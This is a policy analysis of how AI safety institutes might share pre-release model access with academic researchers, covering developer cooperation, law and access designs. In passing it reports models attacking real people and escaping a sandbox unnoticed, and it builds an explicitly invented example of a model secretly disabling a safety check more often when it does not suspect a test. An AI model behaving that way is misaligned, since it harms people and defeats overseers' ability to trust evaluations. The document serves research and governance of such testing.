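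The other possibility is that Anthropic was retaliating. The AI Security Institute published its incident report on 4 August, four weeks before the launch, and most of the attacks on real people in that report came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. IBTimes UK linked the two events in its headline but noted that Anthropic had not. If Anthropic was punishing the institute for embarrassing it, the argument against admitting academics would be much stronger, because publishing criticism is part of their job.

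### Whether criticism costs access

UK AISI's record allows a rough check, because it has published several unflattering results about developers that supply it with models:

| What UK AISI published or co-wrote | Developer | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025: GPT-4.5 often made inaccurate claims when trying to persuade people | OpenAI | Testing of unreleased safeguards continued that summer |
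| August 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions against real people or organisations | OpenAI | Early access to GPT-6 Astra within about a month |
| August 2026: Mythos 5 took 17 such actions | Anthropic | No early access to Mythos 5.1 |
| October 2026: a further study of why Mythos 5 attacked | Anthropic | Results on Mythos 5.2 in its system card, 9 November |
| December 2026: Mythos 5.2 sometimes escaped a sandbox unnoticed | Anthropic | Too early to tell |

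Only one of the four cases with a known outcome is consistent with retaliation, and the US government's policy explains that case at least as well. OpenAI's models behaved badly in the same incident, yet UK AISI got access to Astra. The comparison isn't perfect, because Anthropic's model caused most of the trouble, so Anthropic had more reason to be annoyed.

Anthropic also helped to investigate the incident. When UK AISI published its analysis on 23 October, it referred readers to Anthropic's independent analysis of the same events (UK AISI, 2026). Anthropic's decision to study its critics' transcripts and publish what it found suggests that it did not want to punish them.

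Five cases are too few to prove much, and UK AISI may have withheld its harshest findings to keep developers' cooperation. Its staff depend on future access, which gives them a reason to word criticism carefully. An academic who doesn't expect to test another model might be blunter. These cases show that developers can tolerate measured criticism from a partner they know, but they are weaker evidence of how developers would react to criticism from a stranger.

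### What developers want to keep secret

Developers guard some kinds of access more closely than others. They refused to give Sunak's officials model weights but later let UK AISI test models without safeguards. An academic who asked for weights would meet the same resistance, but one who wanted to put 500 medical questions to an unreleased chatbot, with its filters on, would threaten far less of what the companies care about.

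The institutes also have secrets to protect from the developers. Some researchers worried that a company that could watch UK AISI's tests might adjust its model to pass them. The early agreement on logging and anonymity addressed this worry. UK AISI also promised not to type classified information into the models. Irving told TIME that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that can plan an advanced experiment on the harmless virus can also plan one on the dangerous virus.

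Academics could upset that compromise. A developer might accept anonymous civil servants because the government answers for them, but it would probably want the names of any professors and perhaps a record of what they did. If UK AISI agreed, the developer would learn more about how the institute tests models. That could weaken the government's own tests, even if nobody leaked anything. The institute could limit the damage by giving academics separate accounts and withholding its secret test questions from them.

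### What developers gain from testing

Developers gain from the institutes' tests, so they may keep sharing even if the chance of a leak rises. OpenAI and Anthropic both repaired safeguards after the institutes found weaknesses in them. Both companies then wrote publicly about the work, which suggests they also valued the credibility it gave them.

An invented example shows how the balance might work. Suppose a developer gains £2.5 million a year from an institute's testing, and a leak would cost it £20 million. The leak risks are the illustrative ones used earlier for 100 institute staff and 50 academics:

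| People with access | Yearly chance of a leak | Expected cost | Does the developer still gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 staff | 9.5% | £1.90 million | Yes |
| 100 staff and 50 academics, no precautions | 13.9% | £2.79 million | No |
| 100 staff and 50 academics, with vetting and hosted access for the academics | 10.0% | £1.99 million | Yes |

With these numbers, the argument holds for careless access but not for careful access. If a leak would cost £100 million, the developer wouldn't share even with the staff. The academics might also find something valuable, which would raise the benefit. Adding them would end the developer's cooperation only if their extra cost used up its remaining gain, and the argument alone doesn't show that it would.

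Developers already accept some outside testers of their own choosing. METR tested the model that UK AISI didn't get in September, and Anthropic included a report from METR in the system card for Mythos 5.2. METR's findings don't always favor developers. A few days before Mowshowitz wrote about that card, METR had estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and Mowshowitz used the estimate to criticize Anthropic's assessment of the risks. In the 2025 attack competition, even members of the public got limited use of unreleased models.

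These examples are good evidence that developers will give access to some outsiders besides governments. But the companies picked METR themselves and could negotiate terms with it. If an institute chose the academics, a developer would lose that control, and it might mind that more than the number of people with access. Giving the developer a veto over each academic would solve that problem but would let it exclude its most useful critics.

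### The US government's say

The argument depends on developers deciding who gets access, which was only partly true in 2026. Over the summer the administration began deciding which organisations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's frontier models, according to a CNBC report described in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The government had to approve the companies' lists of partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. In June, *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* had made a similar point about OpenAI's staggered launch. The company's executives said the promised voluntary process did not exist yet, while the government was already asking for a delay.

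An academic scheme could therefore fail even if the developer liked it. A university laboratory in London may have students from a dozen countries, and according to Stan, the US government barred Anthropic for part of the summer from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If UK AISI brought such a laboratory into its tests, American officials would have a new reason to object to the institute's access, and they might do so even if the students never saw a model's weights.

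For UK AISI, then, the argument may be more convincing about the US government than about the developers. US CAISI would face less of this problem if it worked with American citizens at American universities, although many of the best computer science doctoral students at those universities come from abroad.

### What a legal duty to permit testing would change

An institute would have less reason to fear upsetting developers if the law required them to admit testers. In the invented example, a developer that faced careless academic access would lose £0.29 million a year by cooperating, so an expected fine of £1 million for refusing would keep it in the scheme.

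The European Union comes closest to imposing such a duty. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model under Article 92 and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A request for access must state its purpose and set a deadline. The Act also requires the people involved to protect trade secrets, so a developer forced to open its model doesn't have to rely only on the testers' goodwill.

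The Commission may choose its outside evaluators from a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which can include academics. A professor could therefore test a closed model for the Commission even if the developer would have preferred someone else. But the Commission can use this power only to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, so a professor with their own research question still needs the developer's permission.

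American law is further from this. The June 2026 executive order rules out a mandatory licence, and the review process that followed covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). In August it was unclear how the government would enforce the review. The House bill to write US CAISI into law would make the centre's position more secure but would not itself oblige anyone to hand over a model.

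A Senate bill introduced in September 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, goes much further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, and would fine those that don't comply at least $1 million a day. It also provides for independent third-party assessments, which could give universities a role. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

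Britain has no such law either. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, and TIME noted that legislation could replace UK AISI's voluntary agreements with a formal duty to share information. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Jones reports that the bill would ban developing superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor and restrict possible precursors. Monitoring might lead to testing, but private members' bills rarely become law without the government's support. Butcher reported in October that ministers were preparing to call for international regulation, which would take even longer.

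Parliament could guarantee UK AISI some access to every model by law, but doing so could also make the institute's best access worse. The deepest access UK AISI has had, including weekly meetings and real-time classifier scores, went well beyond what a statute is likely to list. A company that resented the law could provide an API key and nothing more.

British law would also be hard to enforce against American companies. If Parliament required Anthropic to give UK AISI a model that the US government had told it not to export, Anthropic would probably keep the model out of Britain to avoid breaking either country's law. A duty to permit testing works best in the country where the developer trains its models.

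Even a strong law requiring developers to admit government testers wouldn't help academics unless it also let the institute bring them in. The law would need to say who may take part, what they must keep secret and what they may publish. With those rules in place, a developer's displeasure would no longer be a good reason for an institute to refuse academics.

### What evidence would settle the question

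Some useful evidence already exists but isn't public. UK AISI could say whether academics with joint posts, such as Yarin Gal when he worked for the taskforce and Oxford, used unreleased models. It could also publish the clauses on contractors and visiting researchers in its testing agreements without revealing anything about a model. If developers have accepted university staff in these roles since 2023, the argument that opening access would cost the institutes their cooperation is much weaker. The institute would know which companies to negotiate with if the agreements forbid it.

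Asking the developers would be easy, but their answers might not predict what they would do, because a company negotiating the terms of access has a reason to exaggerate its objections.

A limited trial would provide better evidence. UK AISI could agree with one developer to include six academics in its tests of two or three successive models. It would record how many days of access it got, which versions the developer supplied and how quickly the developer answered questions. It could compare the results with those for the developer's earlier models and for another developer whose tests included no academics. If access shrank only at the developer in the trial, that would support the argument.

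The events of September 2026 suggest that UK AISI should ask for the reason in writing whenever a developer withholds something, because access to a model can disappear for reasons unrelated to a trial. Otherwise, supporters and opponents of academic access would each explain the gap in the way that suited them, as people can still do with Mythos 5.1.

The academics would also need to publish at least one finding that the developer disliked, because a trial that produced only praise wouldn't test whether criticism makes a developer withdraw. If the developer then gave the same access to its next model, that would be the best evidence yet that an institute can admit academics without losing developers' cooperation.

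A trial this small couldn't measure the risk of leaks. If six people went a year without a leak, the true risk could still be as high as 39 per cent per person, since at that level there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. Showing that the risk was below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 people for a year. A developer that volunteers is also probably more open than the rest, so a good result with one company wouldn't guarantee the same from the others. The institutes would learn more from a bad result, because if even a willing company pulled back, a reluctant one probably would too.

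## Proposals for letting researchers use an institute's access

An institute that has a developer's consent to involve academics could run researchers' tests for them, let researchers work on its own systems, release the logs of its tests after a delay, or recommend researchers to the developer. These options differ widely in cost and in what a researcher can learn.

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, suggested early on that institutes could act as go-betweens. Their study, supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined six developers and drew on interviews with researchers. Developers controlled most access programmes, so they could favour research that suited their priorities or threatened them less commercially. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that an independent body choose the researchers, for both released and unreleased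 models. The bodies they suggested included the AI safety institutes and the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an American public programme that gives researchers computing power and other resources.

### An example to try on each design

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, which experts call evaluation awareness. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants at an event with about 40 experts warned that this makes test results less reliable. They thought evaluators might need access to a model's raw reasoning and internal representations to deal with it.

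The team writes 600 programming tasks in which the model could finish sooner by secretly switching off a safety check. A random half of the tasks contain obvious signs of a test, such as silly company names. The rest look like ordinary work. All the results below are invented.

### Running a researcher's test for them

Harrington and Vermeulen describe a method that OpenMined proposed in 2023. The researcher writes code using a mock model and mock data, then submits it. The developer runs the code on the real model, and the researcher downloads the results. An institute with access to the model could run the code instead of the developer. If the researcher wrote the test in Inspect, the institute could run it with little extra work.

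Only the institute's staff would use the model, so the team would need little vetting. But if the model ran on the developer's servers, the developer might see the team's questions. The institute would decide which results to give the team, perhaps after the developer had checked them for secrets. The team could then publish them without further approval.

If staff needed five days to review the code, two to run it and three to check the results, 20 such projects would take one person about a working year. The computing would cost little. At 50,000 tokens per task, the whole experiment would use 30 million tokens, less than a third of one long run of UK AISI's simulated network attack.

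The design suits questions that a researcher can specify in advance, such as how often a model gives wrong medical advice. It would work poorly for someone looking for a jailbreak, who has to read each answer before deciding what to try next.

In the example, the model switches off the check in 18 of the 300 tasks that look like tests (6 per cent) and in 45 of the 300 realistic ones (15 per cent). The difference is 9 points, give or take about 5. But the model may have recognised some of the realistic tasks as tests too, which would hide part of the effect. If the institute also counts how often the model's reasoning mentions a test, the team can correct for this:

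effect of suspicion = difference in misbehaviour / difference in suspicion

If the reasoning mentions a test in 90 per cent of the obvious cases and 40 per cent of the realistic ones, the effect is 9 / 0.5, or 18 points. The model would misbehave in about 4 per cent of tasks when it suspects a test and about 22 per cent when it doesn't. This assumes that the signs of a test affect the model's behaviour only by making it suspicious.

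### Admitting researchers to the institute's systems

Harrington and Vermeulen also suggest on-site access for research that needs to go deeper, possibly limited to certified auditors under strict confidentiality agreements. An institute could offer something similar:

1. Researchers propose a project, and the institute selects some of them.
2. The institute vets them and gets the developer's consent.
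3. They work on the institute's computers, which record their sessions and stop them from copying the model.
4. Staff check their notes and results before anything leaves.

The researchers would use the model themselves, so the developer would probably want a say over who they are and what they publish. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, is a good starting point for the publication terms. The signatories say that evaluators who work inside AI companies should keep full editorial control, and that companies should be able to redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security. An institute could promise visiting academics the same terms if its agreement with the developer allowed it.

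This design would take the most resources from the institute. If one staff member supervised a team for 20 working days, and vetting, setup and checking took another 15, each visit would use 35 staff days. The secure systems would cost extra. The institute would also have to keep the model long enough for the visit, which it often can't do before release.

Visits would suit people who study a model's internals or need to adapt their experiment as they go. Visits would exclude students who couldn't pass the vetting and academics who couldn't leave their teaching for a month.

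The example team would learn most this way, provided the developer agreed to supply activations. The team could train a probe to detect suspicion that the model doesn't write down. If the probe found suspicion in 95 per cent of the obvious tests and 70 per cent of the realistic tasks, the gap in suspicion would be only 25 points, and the estimated effect of suspicion on misbehaviour would be 9 / 0.25, or 36 points. The model would then misbehave in about 40 per cent of tasks when it had no suspicion, almost twice the estimate from its written reasoning.

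The team could also check the assumption behind the calculation by weakening the pattern linked to suspicion and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Without access to activations, the team could still read the model's raw reasoning to find out what gave each test away, then rewrite the tasks.

### Releasing logs after a delay

An institute could instead publish logs of tests it has already run. It would wait until the developer had released the model and repaired its safeguards, then remove secrets, personal data and dangerous instructions. The developer might also check the logs. Outside researchers would not use the model itself, but they could publish what they found in the logs without asking permission.

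If staff spent ten minutes on each of 2,000 transcripts, the work would take about 42 working days. The institute would do this work only once, however many researchers used the logs. Releasing the logs would also reveal its test questions. It could mostly avoid this by releasing logs only from retired tests, or by sharing them only with registered researchers.

Logs would help people check the institute's published claims, look for cheating or build better monitors. They would be no use for studying questions that the institute's tests didn't cover.

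The example team would have to work with tests that someone else designed. Suppose the model's reasoning mentions a test in 1,600 of the 2,000 transcripts, and the model misbehaves in 5 per cent of those and in 12 per cent of the other 400. This would suggest that suspicion reduces misbehaviour but wouldn't prove it, because the team didn't decide at random which tasks would look like tests. If hacking tests are the easiest for the model to recognise and also give it fewer chances to misbehave, the same gap could appear without any effect of suspicion. The logs would give the team a good reason to run its own experiment, perhaps on the model's successor.

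### Recommending researchers to developers

An institute could also assess researchers and let the developer grant the access. Harrington and Vermeulen discuss a review board that Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford proposed in 2022. Researchers would tell the board their goals, the access they needed and how they would handle ethical problems. The board would recommend projects, and the developer could accept, reject or postpone each one. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed giving several organisations their own API keys to share with researchers they trust. Each organisation would be responsible for any misuse.

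The researchers would use the model on the developer's servers and under its publishing terms. The institute would spend little. If two reviewers each took an hour to review each of 100 applications, they would need 25 working days in total. The institute's recommendation would help most with long projects and with researchers who have no contacts at the company. Longpre and colleagues reported a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI's employees made it easier to get into its programmes.

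Even with a public body involved, the developer could still refuse research it disliked. In 2024 OpenAI promised the US government's NAIRR pilot up to $1.25 million in credits, most of it for work on safety, evaluations and effects on society. Anthropic supported ten researchers through the same pilot, but only for projects on climate change, and it excluded evaluations of its own model, Claude.

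Researchers may also struggle to use the access they are given. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined the public terms of ten academic access programmes as of 19 September 2026. Six didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about its use or results. Lavinda, a chemist who had been awarded a 25-seat AI workspace, also asked a university's IT department for permission to use it with students. Eighteen days later the department had sent only an automatic receipt, and a delay that long would use up all of a five-day test.

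If the developer gave the example team ordinary credits after release, the team could run 6,000 tasks instead of 600 and reduce its margin of error from about 5 points to 1.5. But the team would see the public version, probably without the raw reasoning, so it couldn't separate suspicion from the other effects of the wording. That might be enough for a team that cares mainly about the product people use. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend the ordinary API for such research, because a company might offer a slightly different model through a special API.

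### Which design suits which research

Bucknall and Trager found that the access researchers need varies greatly between fields, so an institute would do better to offer more than one design. The staff times are the illustrative figures used above:

| | Run the test | Admit researchers | Release logs | Recommend researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | Institute staff | Researchers, under supervision | Institute staff, in earlier tests | Researchers, if the developer agrees |
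| Who controls publication | Institute, perhaps with the developer | Institute, and probably the developer | Both before the logs come out, neither afterwards | Developer, through its terms |
| Staff time | 10 days per project | 35 days per visit, plus secure systems | 42 days per 2,000 transcripts | 25 days per 100 applications |
| Best for | Fixed questions | Model internals and adaptive attacks | Checking claims and building monitors | Long projects |
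| Poor for | Exploration | People who can't travel or pass vetting | New questions | Research the developer dislikes |
| What the example team learns | Size of the effect, if it gets counts of suspicion | Size and probably cause | A possible link | Effect of the wording on the released model |

Running tests looks like the best place to start. It could give the example team a useful answer before release, and the developer wouldn't have to trust new people with the model. The institute could save visits for projects that need access to a model's internals.

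US CAISI could struggle to find even 10 days per project. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* gives the centre's budget as $15 million, higher than the $10 million ABC News reported, but still describes it as too small for systematic testing. UK AISI has more capacity, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn it against overstretching its technical staff. They think doing less pre-release testing would free up some capacity.

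### Calls for legal powers

Other proposals focus on getting governments more access. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (May 2024) argued that voluntary testing was failing in Britain. The research institute had interviewed dozens of specialists in industry, civil society and academia, who saw some value in evaluations but thought the tests were easy to game and could miss how people would use a product in practice. A company could also change a model after the test, so that the results no longer applied to the version the public got.

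The Ada Lovelace Institute called for laws that would let UK AISI and other regulators demand models, training data and documents, and block unsafe releases. It estimated that an effective regulator usually costs more than £100 million a year, well above UK AISI's £66 million. It suggested that industry fees or levies might have to cover the cost. It did not propose letting academics use UK AISI's access, but they would have gained from UK AISI's findings, because the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted public bodies to produce evidence that civil society could act on.

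Three months later, Harrington and Vermeulen went further, writing that the law might need to guarantee access for authorised researchers as well as for the institutes, because developers had been reluctant to work with UK AISI. They based this idea on Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from very large online platforms. A platform can object only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. A similar rule for AI models would prevent developers from refusing a study because it might embarrass them.

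British critics were still asking for legal powers in 2026. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported in July that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British policy, including a lack of statutory powers for model access and no independent checks on companies' safety claims. In the United States, Third Way wants mandatory tests and a ban on publicly releasing models that fail them.

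### What has been adopted

Developers and governments have mostly adopted the recommendations that leave developers in control:

| Recommendation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Subsidised API access (Harrington and Vermeulen) | Adopted by several developers, in some cases before the study |
| An independent body to choose researchers (Harrington and Vermeulen) | Partly: NAIRR allocates resources, but no institute has announced a programme that selects academics to use unreleased models |
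| Running a researcher's code on a closed model (OpenMined) | US CAISI and OpenMined have studied related methods since March 2026 but don't offer a service |
| Legal power to demand a model (Ada Lovelace Institute) | In force for the European Commission since August 2026; not adopted in Britain |
| Legal power to block a release in Britain (Ada Lovelace Institute) | Not adopted |
| Legal right of access for outside researchers (Harrington and Vermeulen) | Not adopted for closed models in Britain or the United States |

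Subsidised access has grown the most. Lavinda reports that Anthropic alone announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. These seats help academics use AI in their work but don't let them test a model before release.

A newer route bypasses the institutes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of their own employees. Apollo welcomed the commitment but warned that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Embedded evaluators could get deeper access than any institute can pass on. But this access would probably go to specialist organisations, and the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter also asked companies to give independent researchers more access.

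### The danger of a government gatekeeper

If an institute chose the researchers, it could be as selective as developers are. OpenAI acknowledged that the outsiders it invited to test GPT-4 were mostly English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain. A government body might favour security research, or choose people unlikely to embarrass it or its partners.

There is good reason to worry about the choice of subjects. UK AISI dropped bias from its remit in February 2025. The AI Now Institute's *Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* cites UK AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a similar shift towards security in the American institute. An academic who wanted to test whether an unreleased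 model treats dialect speakers unfairly might therefore lose out to one who studies hacking.

Some of UK AISI's grants went to subjects outside security, which is evidence against this worry. But money is easier to divide among subjects than five days with an unreleased model, and an institute under pressure would probably give those days to work on its own priorities.

It is harder to show that an institute would prefer agreeable researchers, because no public programme exists to judge. An institute would have an incentive to do so, since it needs developers' goodwill. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of hiring software, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

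One remedy is to separate scientific judgement from security vetting. A research council could pick the best proposals, and the institute could reject applicants only on security grounds and would have to give written reasons. UK AISI's first grants came close to this. Outside funding bodies ran the selection, and the shortlist could be partly random. An institute could go further and draw lots among all proposals that met the standard, which would make it hard to favour friends or punish critics.

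An institute could also reserve some tests for subjects outside security. If it ran 20 tests a year for researchers and kept six for work on bias, health or education, those six would take 60 staff days. Longpre and colleagues suggested that several organisations have their own keys, which would also help because a researcher rejected by one could apply to another. Harrington and Vermeulen warned against leaving outside research to any single organisation, such as an institute, because that would narrow the range of expertise and create a bottleneck.

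None of these remedies would stop a developer from vetoing the people an independent panel had chosen. The institute could at least publish how many proposals each developer rejected, on which subjects and for what reasons. If a developer accepted every proposal on hacking and refused every one on deception, outsiders could see the pattern without learning anything confidential about the model.
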